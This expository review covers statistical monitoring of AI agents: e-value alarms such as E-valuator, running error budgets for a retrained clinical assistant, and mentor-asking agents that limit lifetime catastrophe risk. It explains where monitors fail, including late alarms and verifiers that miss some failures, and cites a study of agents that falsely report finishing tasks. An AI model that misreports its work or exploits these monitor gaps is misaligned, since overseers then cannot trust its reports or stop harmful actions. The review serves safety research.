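To see why, suppose each bettor stops on reaching 1/α. Stopping early cannot raise the average wealth in a fair game, so the average is still at most 1. If a share p of bettors reach 1/α, the average is at least p/α, because nobody has less than zero. So p/α is at most 1, which means p is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the everyday example that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

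The inequality is anytime-valid, meaning it holds at all times simultaneously. The steps don't have to be independent, but the odds have to be fair after every possible history.

Of all such bets, dividing the two probabilities, as in the example, makes the average logarithm of the wealth grow fastest in failing runs, but this growth can still be slow. With the marks above, a failing run takes between 29 and 35 steps on average to set off the alarm. If every run ended after ten steps, the alarm would catch 17% of failing runs and stop 0.7% of successful ones, far below the 5% limit.

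The limit is loose here because it also covers runs that never end. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows how to lower the threshold if the designer commits to a maximum run length. In the ten-step example, a threshold of 7 would catch 39% of failing runs and stop 4.2% of successful ones. On runs of unlimited length, the same threshold would stop between 7% and 14% of successful runs and break the limit.

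### From verifier scores to an alarm

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turned this idea into a monitor for AI agents. After each action, a verifier scores the run so far, usually with an estimate of the chance that it will succeed. The evidence against the run after t steps is

M_t = P(scores so far, if the run fails) / P(scores so far, if the run succeeds).

Nobody knows these two probabilities for a real agent, so the method estimates their ratio from past runs. People only have to label each past run as a success or a failure, not each step. For every step number, the researchers train a simple classifier that takes the scores up to that step and estimates the chance of success. By Bayes' rule,

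M_t = (chance of failure / chance of success) × (share of past runs that succeeded / share that failed).

If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 10% chance of success, the evidence for failure is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. The 9 is the classifier's odds of failure (0.9/0.1), and the 1.5 (0.6/0.4) corrects for how often the agent succeeds in general.

Sadhuka and colleagues show that a seemingly simpler rule, stopping any run whose estimated chance of success falls to 1% or less, doesn't limit false alarms to 1%, even if the estimates are perfectly calibrated. In their example, the verifier estimates a 0.5% chance of success for 99% of runs and a 50% chance for the rest. Of 100,000 runs, 495 in the first group and 500 in the second would succeed if allowed to finish. The rule stops every run in the first group, so it stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

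### Why the threshold needs calibration

With the exact ratio, Ville's inequality would allow an alarm threshold of 1/α without further data. But an estimated ratio may no longer be a fair bet. If the designer in the earlier example overestimated the factor for a poor mark as 2.5 instead of 2, wealth would grow by 10% per step on average even in successful runs, and after 50 steps the average would be 117 instead of 1. E-valuator re-estimates the whole ratio at each step, so its errors don't necessarily multiply like this, but there is still no guarantee that the average stays at or below 1.

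Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take the threshold from a separate set of successful runs. For each run, they record the highest value M_t reached. A false alarm occurs exactly when this value exceeds the threshold, so they need only one number per run, as in KnowNo. They then set the threshold to one of these values, high enough that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction α of new successful runs will exceed it.

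This requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, the same formula as for clean test runs. The method never raises an alarm if it has fewer. In their experiments, the researchers assigned 90% of the user's limit to α and 10% to δ. With that split, a 5% limit needs 116 successful runs and a 1% limit needs 765. The method sets aside half of its data to train the classifiers, so an agent that succeeds half the time would need about 3,000 labelled runs for the 1% limit.

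The calibrated threshold works for any score, however badly estimated, but unlike the threshold from Ville's inequality, it requires new successful runs to be independent draws from the same source as the calibration runs. As with ToolChain-CRC, a threshold calibrated on short runs may stop too many successful runs on longer tasks, here because M_t has more chances to reach a high value.

An alarm threshold can also miss most failures in runs from a new source, even when the monitor's risk ranking carries over. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applied a different monitor, unchanged, to 1,882 runs from another project. The monitor still ranked a random failing run as riskier than a random healthy one about 75% of the time, but at its 5% false-alarm setting it detected only 4.8% of the failures.

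### Six datasets and three agents

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions, including medical ones. They used three agents. Two of them, Aviary and OctoTools, called tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 rated their progress after each call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, and its verifier was a small model trained to grade such steps. They calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits.

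They compared E-valuator with four simpler rules. Two stop a run when the verifier's estimate drops below α, one using the original estimate and the other a recalibrated one. A third applies the calibrated threshold directly to the verifier's score. The fourth uses the estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality, made slightly less strict at the last step. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, at a false-alarm limit of 40%. The source gives no figures here for the recalibrated verifier.

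| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's own estimate | 60% | 84% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
| Ratio with Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |

E-valuator stayed within every limit tested on all six datasets, and it caught at least as many failures as any other rule that did so. Two rules caught more failures, but both exceeded the limit. E-valuator and the third rule use the same kind of threshold, so E-valuator's gain over that rule comes from combining the scores into a ratio.

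A 40% limit is very loose, and a rule that stops 31% of good runs would annoy most users. Part of the problem is the verifiers, which ranked a successful run above a failing one between 59% and 70% of the time, averaged over all steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

Stopping failing runs early also saves tokens. On one dataset, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. Skipping a random fifth of the tasks would use the same number of tokens and keep 80% of the accuracy, so the monitor adds up to ten percentage points. In one result on the MATH problems, accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, or 86% of the original, with 84% of the tokens. That is only slightly better than skipping tasks at random, although rules based on the verifier's score alone needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

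Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, independently tested E-valuator on mathematics problems and harmful conversations and confirmed that its threshold needs calibration. On answers from Mistral-7B, E-valuator exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% with the plain 1/α threshold but stayed within them with the calibrated one.

But they disagree about speed. In their tests on mathematics, a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score flagged wrong answers after about half of the steps, much earlier than E-valuator. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the reverse on the same problems. At a 30% limit, E-valuator raised alarms after 5.5 steps on average, while the other rules took at least 6.8. The two groups used different verifiers and measured delay differently. With a good verifier, one low score may be enough, and the extra classifiers may add little.

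### Good runs stopped and bad runs missed

E-valuator limits how often the monitor stops a run that would have succeeded. This does not limit how often failing runs get through, because a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms.

The share of failures among the runs that finish therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the HotpotQA rates, 31% and 78%, applied to three agents. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, about 3% of the runs that the monitor lets finish are failures. The share is 24% for an agent that succeeds on half its tasks and 74% for one that succeeds on 10%. The false-alarm guarantee holds in all three cases.

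The number of missed failures also depends on the verifier. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that wrongly report that they have finished a task. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the best language-model judge caught 13% of these false reports, barely more than random flagging would. A small classifier trained to detect them caught 72%, though half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. A monitor built on the judge could meet a strict false-alarm limit and still miss most of these failures.

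Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user could limit missed failures instead by swapping the two hypotheses. The test would then start from the assumption that the run will fail, invert the ratio, and clear the run only when the evidence for success is strong enough. It would clear at most a chosen share of failing runs. A run without enough evidence either way would count as unsafe, whereas the original test lets it continue.

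The swapped test needs failing runs for calibration, as do the alarms described earlier that must catch most failures. At a 1% limit and with the same division of the data, it needs 1,530 failing runs. An agent that fails 1% of the time would take about 153,000 runs to produce that many.

Schirmer and colleagues controlled missed failures more directly, by using incorrect answers to set the alarm threshold so that few would go undetected. The share of missed failures stayed within the chosen limit in their tests, but strict limits led to many false alarms. False alarms were more common with Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than with Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A monitor that has to catch nearly every failure may therefore reject a large share of a reliable agent's good work.

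A test can also limit both errors if it is allowed to remain undecided. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Abraham Wald's classical method, which rejects the hypothesis when the ratio reaches 1/α, accepts it when the ratio falls to β, and collects more data in between. With both error rates at 5%, Wald's method takes about 140 tosses on average to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, while the best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280.

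However, a monitor cannot extend a run to collect more scores. In the example with fine and poor marks, an agent would need 11 fine marks in a row before the ratio fell from 1 to 0.05, so a ten-step run could not get clearance even if every mark were fine.

### Alarms that come too late

In E-valuator, the verifier scores each action after the agent has carried it out. If the fifth action deletes the only copy of a database, even an immediate alarm comes too late to prevent the loss. The false-alarm limit still holds, and the run still counts in the statistics as a failure that the monitor caught.

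A designer could have the verifier score proposed actions before they take effect and calibrate on those scores, much as G-CARB stops an agent before a risky action. But because the test accumulates evidence, a good record delays its response to a single bad step, such as deleting a database. After ten fine marks, the wealth in the example is down to 0.056. To raise it to 20 at once, the next score would have to be about 355 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

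Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, reduce this delay with a different hypothesis. Their monitor watches a program that follows an object through a video. It tests whether the expected tracking quality in every frame stays at or above a tolerance ε, not whether the whole video will end well. If q is the measured quality, between 0 and 1, each frame multiplies the bettor's wealth by

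1 + λ(ε − q).

The stake λ depends on recent frames and can fall to zero while tracking is good, so the bettor need not lose money during that time. The factor averages at most 1 whenever the hypothesis is true, so Ville's threshold applies without an estimated ratio. With a tolerance of 0.5 and the maximum stake of 1, twelve consecutive frames with a quality of 0.2 would set off an alarm at the 5% level. That is less than half a second of video at 30 frames per second, but an agent with access to a bank account could do serious harm in twelve actions. The guarantee covers only the measured quality, so if the measure is the tracker's own confidence, the test cannot detect a tracker that confidently follows the wrong object.

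On longer agent runs, the delay can be much greater. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitored a coding agent based on an 8-billion-parameter model for up to 500 steps per run. Their program learns readable rules about signs of trouble, such as repeated actions that fail, and bets on how often the rules apply. They proved limits on false alarms and missed failures, provided that the runs are exchangeable within each group and that removing one run from the training data only slightly changes the learned monitor's behavior.

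In the test, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. With only 22 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The settings allowed alarms from step 50 onward, but the size of the bets kept the evidence from reaching the threshold before step 73, even if the rules applied at every step. This monitor can save money on failing runs, but it cannot prevent an irreversible mistake in the first 72 steps.

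## A running error budget for a model that keeps learning

E-valuator's false-alarm limit covers new runs from the same source as its calibration runs. Retraining the model every week changes that source each time. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) therefore replaces a threshold calibrated once with evidence that accumulates with every answer the model gives.

The example is a hypothetical hospital whose AI assistant answers clinical questions and learns from the hospital's own records each week. A contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail a rule-based check of doses, unsafe prescriptions and cited guidelines. The limit applies continuously to this hospital's own answers, so the hospital cannot pool its results with those of other hospitals or wait for a quarterly average. The hospital can withhold any answer it does not trust. The deployment is in effect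 a single run with no fixed end.

### Three promises about a stream

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), controls the long-run average. It is the basis of the self-correcting method described at the beginning. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, write its threshold update as

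new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − α),

where a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 lets every option into the answer set, so no miss can occur and the threshold falls again. The threshold therefore stays within a narrow range. Its total change is η times the number of misses above the target, so that number can never exceed (1 + η)/η. With η at 0.1, the limit is 11 extra misses, whatever the data. After 10,000 answers this hardly matters, but the first 11 answers could all be misses.

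Holding the average this tightly also has a drawback. A method with exactly a 5% chance of error on each of 10,000 independent answers would make 500 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. To stay within 11 errors of the target, a method has to raise the chance of error after a stretch with fewer errors than expected and lower it after a stretch with more. Gui and colleagues prove that some such drawback is unavoidable if the allowed deviation of the average shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of answers.

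Counting withheld answers as error-free can also make the average error rate lower than the rate among released answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, counted them this way when applying adaptive conformal inference to release decisions. When the model moved to a different dataset on which its error rate was above the target, the error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, at every step size tested. The method did much better when the data changed gradually.

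NEX-Conf, which Barber and colleagues published in 2023, instead reweights past cases to limit the chance of error at each moment. This chance is an average over everything that could have happened up to then. Suppose 20 hospitals each have a 5% limit of this kind, and each week all the answers at a different hospital fail. The average error rate across the hospitals is 5% every week, but after 20 weeks each hospital has had a week in which every answer failed.

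The hospital in the example needs a limit that holds for its own data stream at all times simultaneously. E-processes can provide one, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the evidence ever becomes misleadingly strong.

### Errors among released answers

*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) had already used e-processes in this way. Its method starts at the most cautious setting, which has no risk, and keeps an e-process for each looser setting. It moves to a looser setting only if the e-processes for that setting and every looser setting before it have passed. If risk never falls as settings get looser, the method can reach an unsafe setting only if the e-process at the borderline between safe and unsafe passes by mistake. Limiting the chance of that mistake to 5% therefore limits the chance of ever choosing an unsafe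 setting to 5%, however many settings there are.

Labels can be expensive, so the method can also check only a random sample of cases and give each checked case more weight. In image-classification tests with a labelling budget of 30%, fewer than 5% of trials had an unsafe setting.

The method is unsuitable for the hospital for two reasons. Xu and colleagues assume that cases are independent and come from a fixed source, and they leave changing data to future work. They also limit the failure rate over all cases, including those where the system withholds its answer, so the rate among released answers can be much higher. When Khosravi and Huo tried the method on simulated data with a 10% limit, the failure rate was 4.2% over all questions and 14.7% among released answers.

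The difference comes from how the e-process treats a withheld answer. Xu and colleagues' formula gives a withheld answer zero loss, so withholding counts as evidence of safety and increases the bettor's wealth, whereas Khosravi and Huo leave the wealth unchanged.

### One bet for each threshold

Their method gives each answer a risk score. For most tests, the researchers drew five answers to each question, kept the most common one and based its score on how many of the others disagreed. The operator chooses among 15 thresholds and may release every answer that scores at or below the chosen one.

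Each threshold has its own e-process, which starts at 1 and bets that fewer than 5% of the answers under that threshold fail. After the operator has released or withheld an answer, the check examines it in either case. Every threshold that would have allowed its release then updates its wealth. If λ is the size of the bet, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λα if the answer passes, and 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails.

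At a 5% budget, the largest bet the method allows is 0.53. With that bet, a pass increases the wealth by 2.6% and a failure halves it, so one failure cancels about 27 passes.

The method sets the bet from earlier results under the same threshold:

λ = (α − failure rate so far) / (1 − α)².

If 2% of those answers have failed, λ is 0.033, so a pass adds 0.17% and a failure removes 3.2%. If more than 5% have failed, the bet is zero.

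A threshold is certified when its wealth reaches 300. This figure comes from the union bound. The researchers allow a 5% chance of certifying any unsafe threshold, and dividing that equally among 15 thresholds leaves 1 in 300 for each. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching 300 takes less than twice as long as reaching 20, the wealth a threshold would need if there were only one.

The operator always uses the most permissive certified threshold, and releases nothing until one has passed.

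### What the updates may change

The bets stay fair even if the assistant's training changes the data, as long as the model and its scores are fixed before the current answer is checked. The result of the check can then affect only later answers. Retraining between answers meets this condition.

The proof also requires that the failure rate never fall as the threshold becomes more permissive. Khosravi and Huo meet this requirement by adjusting the scores once on separate data, but later training could undo the adjustment.

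The most demanding assumption is that a threshold stays safe once certified, because the basic algorithm never withdraws a certificate. Suppose the hospital has released 10,000 answers with a 2% failure rate when an update raises the rate for new answers to 20%. The overall rate passes 5% after another 2,000 answers, and the algorithm keeps releasing answers at the same threshold. In a live test on mathematics problems, the model's accuracy moved between 40% and 56% from one round of training to the next, and the estimated highest safe threshold dropped three times in seven updates.

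A second version of the algorithm therefore cancels all certificates at planned times and starts again. The researchers recommend restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 questions when the data change moderately. The operator can also declare an allowance for drift, which raises the error limit by that amount. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) aims to accept a model update only if the update improves accuracy on new data without reducing accuracy on earlier data.

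### The limit after each released answer

Let N be the number of answers released so far. Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and for all N at once,

failure rate ≤ α + drift allowance + c₁√(L/N) + c₂L/N,

where L = ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e), and c₁ and c₂ are constants. L grows so slowly that the slack shrinks roughly like one over the square root of N. The tests used a δ of 10%, which gives 80% confidence in the whole bound.

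The proof's own constants give the following limits for a 5% budget without drift.

| Answers released | Limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 109 |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 702 |
| 100,000 | 5.6% | 5,639 |

Some slack is unavoidable, because a single failure on the first released answer makes the failure rate 100%. But the hospital's contract allows none, and Khosravi and Huo describe an early cluster of failures as a breach. The bound is weakest during that early period.

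### How long a small margin takes to prove

The time to certify a threshold depends on its safety margin η, which is the share of questions it would release multiplied by the gap between its failure rate and the budget. For a fixed bet and no drift, the expected number of questions is at most

4(ln 300 + 1) / η².

Halving the margin makes this limit four times as long. The table assumes a 5% budget and a threshold that would release half of all answers. The last column gives the time, estimated from the average growth of the wealth under the method's usual bet.

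| Failure rate | Margin η | Limit from the formula | Estimate with the usual bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 67,000 questions | 6,500 |
| 2% | 0.015 | 119,000 | 12,000 |
| 3% | 0.010 | 268,000 | 26,000 |
| 4% | 0.005 | 1.1 million | 105,000 |

At 1,000 questions a week, the hospital would need about half a year to certify the threshold with a 3% failure rate. It would retrain the assistant about 26 times before releasing any answers.

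Restarts make this worse because, with the usual bet, even a threshold whose answers never fail needs about 2,000 checked answers to pass at a 5% budget, and more after each restart. If the hospital restarted every 2,000 questions, it would release almost no answers.

Khosravi and Huo prove that certification time grows with 1/η² under any test, and conclude that only better scores can speed it up. At a tight budget, however, the size of the bet also matters. With the largest allowed bet, a threshold with a 3% failure rate would pass after about 2,600 questions instead of 26,000. But a threshold with a 4% failure rate would probably never pass, because the same bet would lose money on average.

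### Replayed, reordered and live streams

The researchers first replayed recorded answers to eight sets of questions on medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. They tested each set at six budgets from 5% to 30%, with ten random orders per budget, which gave 480 streams. The models did not learn during these tests, and each stream repeated the same questions 30 times.

After a burn-in period of 500 releases, the failure rate among released answers stayed within the budget in all 480 streams. NEX-Conf's failure rate exceeded it in 142 streams. Adaptive conformal inference, which controls a different average, had a failure rate above the budget in at least one stream for about two-thirds of the 48 combinations of questions and budget.

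Khosravi and Huo's method released nothing in 15 of those combinations. At the hospital's 5% budget, it released answers on only one set, grade-school mathematics, where the model's baseline failure rate was 5.0%. It released 71.7% of the answers in that set, and 2.6% of those failed. At the same budget, it released nothing on the four medical sets, where the models failed 21% to 32% of the time.

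Some withholding is unavoidable when a model fails more often than the budget allows. If μ is the model's failure rate, Kotte shows that any method has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the answers. For the medical set with a 31.5% failure rate, this is 28%. Reaching that minimum would require scores that rank every failing answer below every sound one.

For the next 160 streams, the researchers put the questions in difficult orders, such as easy ones before hard ones. Their method again had no violations, but it released nothing under 9 of the 16 conditions. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the budget in 135 streams and NEX-Conf in 99.

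The models learned during the live tests, which produced 10,300 new answers in five settings. After every 100 questions, the researchers trained the model on its answers that had passed the check. With error budgets of 15% to 40%, the method released between 52% and 91% of answers, and the researchers counted no violations in 100 replays. But the replays shuffled the recorded answers, mixing answers from before and after each update. A hospital would get the updates in order, and a bad update would affect every answer until the next one.

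The number of violations also depends on how far the failure rate can exceed the budget before it counts as one. On the mathematics problems with a 40% budget, the running failure rate reached 57.7% in at least one replay after the burn-in period. The researchers did not count this as a violation because they compared the rate with the budget plus the slack their theorem allows.

### A check on every answer

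The algorithm checks withheld answers as well as released ones. If the hospital checked only released answers, it could never gather evidence for a more permissive threshold, and without some certification before deployment it could never start releasing answers at all. The checks therefore can't depend on patient outcomes, because nobody acts on a withheld answer.

A rule-based check can examine both kinds, but it may also be fast enough to run before release, in which case an operator could block every answer that fails. In one of the researchers' tests, the check took 59 microseconds and the answer took about 17 seconds. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents, in which a fixed program allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. A running error budget is useful mainly when the check is too slow or expensive to run before each answer is released,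 such as a pharmacist's review at the end of the day.

Slow checks also delay certification, and failures can accumulate in the meantime. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that cannot keep track of every pending case and so lose some results. Khosravi and Huo also tested a version that checks a random sample of answers. When it checked one answer in ten, the first certificate took 705 questions on average instead of 70. The running failure rate crossed the 40% budget in 6 of 20 streams, compared with 1 of 20 when the method checked every answer.

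The guarantee covers only failures that the check detects. If the check misses half of all harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, a 5% budget allows about 10% of released answers to be harmful. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that when a system relies on code to enforce a rule that code cannot decide, violations go unnoticed and every copy of the system repeats them.

### Five hundred failures within the budget

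Even with a perfect check and no slack, a 5% budget over 10,000 released answers permits 500 failures. The budget doesn't limit how serious those failures are or, if the released items are an agent's actions, how many runs they affect.

An operator could treat a whole run as one released item, but the budget would still be a failure rate. A 1% limit on the chance of any failure in 10,000 releases again requires a failure rate of about one in a million. To certify a threshold at that level, the method would need about 11 million checked answers without a failure if it used the largest allowed bet, or almost 6 trillion with its usual bet.

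## An agent with a mentor: limiting the chance of catastrophe over a lifetime

Khosravi and Huo's method learns from failures after they happen, so it can't help if the first failure is irreparable. An agent that can learn only by trying things can't find out whether an untried action is good or disastrous without taking it. One branch of learning theory therefore gives the agent a mentor, a person or trusted system that it can ask before it acts. The aim is to keep the chance of any catastrophe over the agent's lifetime low while the agent asks less and less often.

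### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a situation at each step and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the action the mentor would take. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a vehicle crash. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before, and the agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs.

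This product is the chance of getting through the whole sequence without a catastrophe. It is the survival formula from the beginning, with each payoff equal to 1 minus the hazard rate. The steps don't have to be independent, because each payoff is conditional on the agent surviving the earlier steps. If one hidden cause makes several steps dangerous, the later payoffs reflect it.

The agent never sees the payoffs. People can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was, so the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

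### Average regret and total regret

Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a reference policy, here the mentor's. They usually aim for sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average per step falls toward zero.

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's added risks sum to √T after T steps. After 10,000 steps the total is 100 and the average is 1%, which is good progress by the usual standard. But if the risk of catastrophe is 1% at every step, the agent survives all 10,000 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Uneven risks with the same average make survival even less likely. After a million steps the average falls to 0.1%, but the chance of survival is below 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

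Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret over the whole sequence:

regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

They require subconstant regret, meaning that the expected value of this difference approaches zero as T grows, even for the worst payoffs and mentor their assumptions allow. With a perfectly safe mentor, a regret of 1% over 10,000 steps allows an average risk of about one in a million per step, and the same regret over a longer life allows less risk per step.

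Living longer does not lower the risk an agent has already taken. The designer fixes the agent's lifetime T in advance, whereas the shrinking budgets are for runs of unknown length. An agent with a longer planned life has to be more careful from its first step.

### Why rare questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that the goal is impossible in general. If an agent asks a number of questions that grows more slowly than T, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In some environments, then, an agent that asks this rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

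The proof constructs such an environment by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections and tossing a coin for each one to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action is safe throughout the section, while the risk of the wrong one rises from zero at the edges to a small peak in the middle. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

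With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent guesses wrong in half of these on average, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. If the risk peaks at 1 in 20,000, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The risks then add up to 11.25, and the agent survives with probability e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

The construction works only if the number of sections is well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask in every one. With too many, the peaks become harmless, because risk in the proof can change only gradually between neighboring situations, so a narrow section can't contain a high peak. If there were as many sections as steps, an agent that was wrong every time could still have about a 61% chance of surviving.

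### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Gradual change in risk is also what lets an agent learn from a few answers. Plaut and colleagues call their version of it local generalization. For any two situations x and x′, and some constant L,

|payoff in x of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

If L is 0.1 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the mentor's earlier answer adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. Without this assumption, a single wrong action could be fatal no matter how familiar the situation looked. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in that case, an agent that rarely asks fails even if the mentor follows a very simple rule, such as taking one action inside a single interval and the other everywhere else.

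The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c meters", the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are somewhat random, meaning that no small group of them is far more likely than under a uniform draw. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition. The impossible environment above meets neither condition, because its number of separate coin tosses grows without limit.

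The algorithm first approximates the class with a finite list of candidate policies. At each step it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability and, when it does, lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer. It then picks a candidate, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and gets that candidate's proposed action. Before acting, it searches the unfamiliar situations it has asked about for the nearest one in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

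The weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how much each disagreement can cost. If the agent disagrees 1,000 times and each disagreement adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk, its chance of survival is at most one percentage point below the mentor's. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

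- regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and
- the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

In one dimension these are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6). The total added risk and the share of steps with a question both approach zero.

### When actions change the environment

This result compares the agent and the mentor in the situations the agent reached, which can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the first action leads irreversibly either to a place with a reward of 1 at every step or to a place with no reward. An agent stuck in the second place does as well as anyone could there.

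In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each go through its own sequence of T steps. In the example, an agent that chose wrongly would have a regret of about T. The agent now has to collect rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, it never gets a reset, and it may be unable to return from some states.

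Local generalization here also covers the environment's responses. Reusing the mentor's action from a nearby state may change the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance between the two states. The algorithm still follows a learned policy in familiar states and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

The proof builds on the fact that the agent never observes payoffs. Its behavior is the same whatever the payoffs are, so the limit on regret holds for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that measure how far the agent's actions shift the probabilities of the next state away from the mentor's. If these shifts add up to little, the agent and the mentor visit much the same states and earn much the same rewards. The exact relation is

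regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × regret in avoiding catastrophe,

where the regret on the right adds up the differences in payoff at each step. If that sum is 0.1% over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 10 of a possible 10,000 units of reward.

The total regret in reward and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is sublinear. This weaker standard is acceptable for reward because it still rules out a fixed chance of an early catastrophe that ends all later rewards. An agent with a 5% chance of such a catastrophe at the start would lose 5% of T on average, which is linear in T. But a catastrophe near the end of the agent's life removes little reward, so an operator who cares about the harm itself still needs the subconstant limit.

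According to Plaut and colleagues, the only earlier papers with comparable guarantees on reward assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask the mentor about every one. However, one of those papers, by Vanessa Kosoy, guarantees that the agent eventually does as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent nearly matches the mentor.

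The randomness condition now applies to the environment, which is a problem for software because a command that always has the same result is not random. A programming agent would therefore probably need a mentor whose policy meets the stricter Littlestone condition.

### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier proved a lifetime guarantee that uses no measure of similarity. Their agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models and a degree of belief in each, which it updates by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward across them. A β closer to 1 includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

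To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It asks when the modeled mentor would earn more in the modeled world than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its worst-case earnings are zero.

The guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of a company's customer records. Let w be the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world. Now imagine a doom version of that model, which is identical until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If the agent's initial belief in the doom version is c × w, then

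P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w).

Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio c between the agent's beliefs in them. The agent considers the doom version as long as it assigns that version more than 1 − β of its belief. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor. The doom version can drop out only if the agent's belief in the true model falls very low. By the same reasoning as for the bettor's wealth in E-valuator, the chance that this belief ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k.

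The bound doesn't contain T, so it covers the agent's whole life, however long. It also covers events that nobody has thought to describe. Risk doesn't accumulate across events, because all events with a ratio of at least c are safe as long as belief in the true model stays high enough.

This guarantee requires the agent to be extremely pessimistic. If w and c are both one in a thousand, a 1% limit requires β to be 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could raise w close to 1 but would not change c. The required β would then fall to 99.999%.

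The assumptions are strong in other ways. The agent's lists must include the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy, and the rewards it actually receives must never fall to zero. The list of world models must also include the doom versions, so the guarantee covers only events that a program could recognize within set limits on time and memory.

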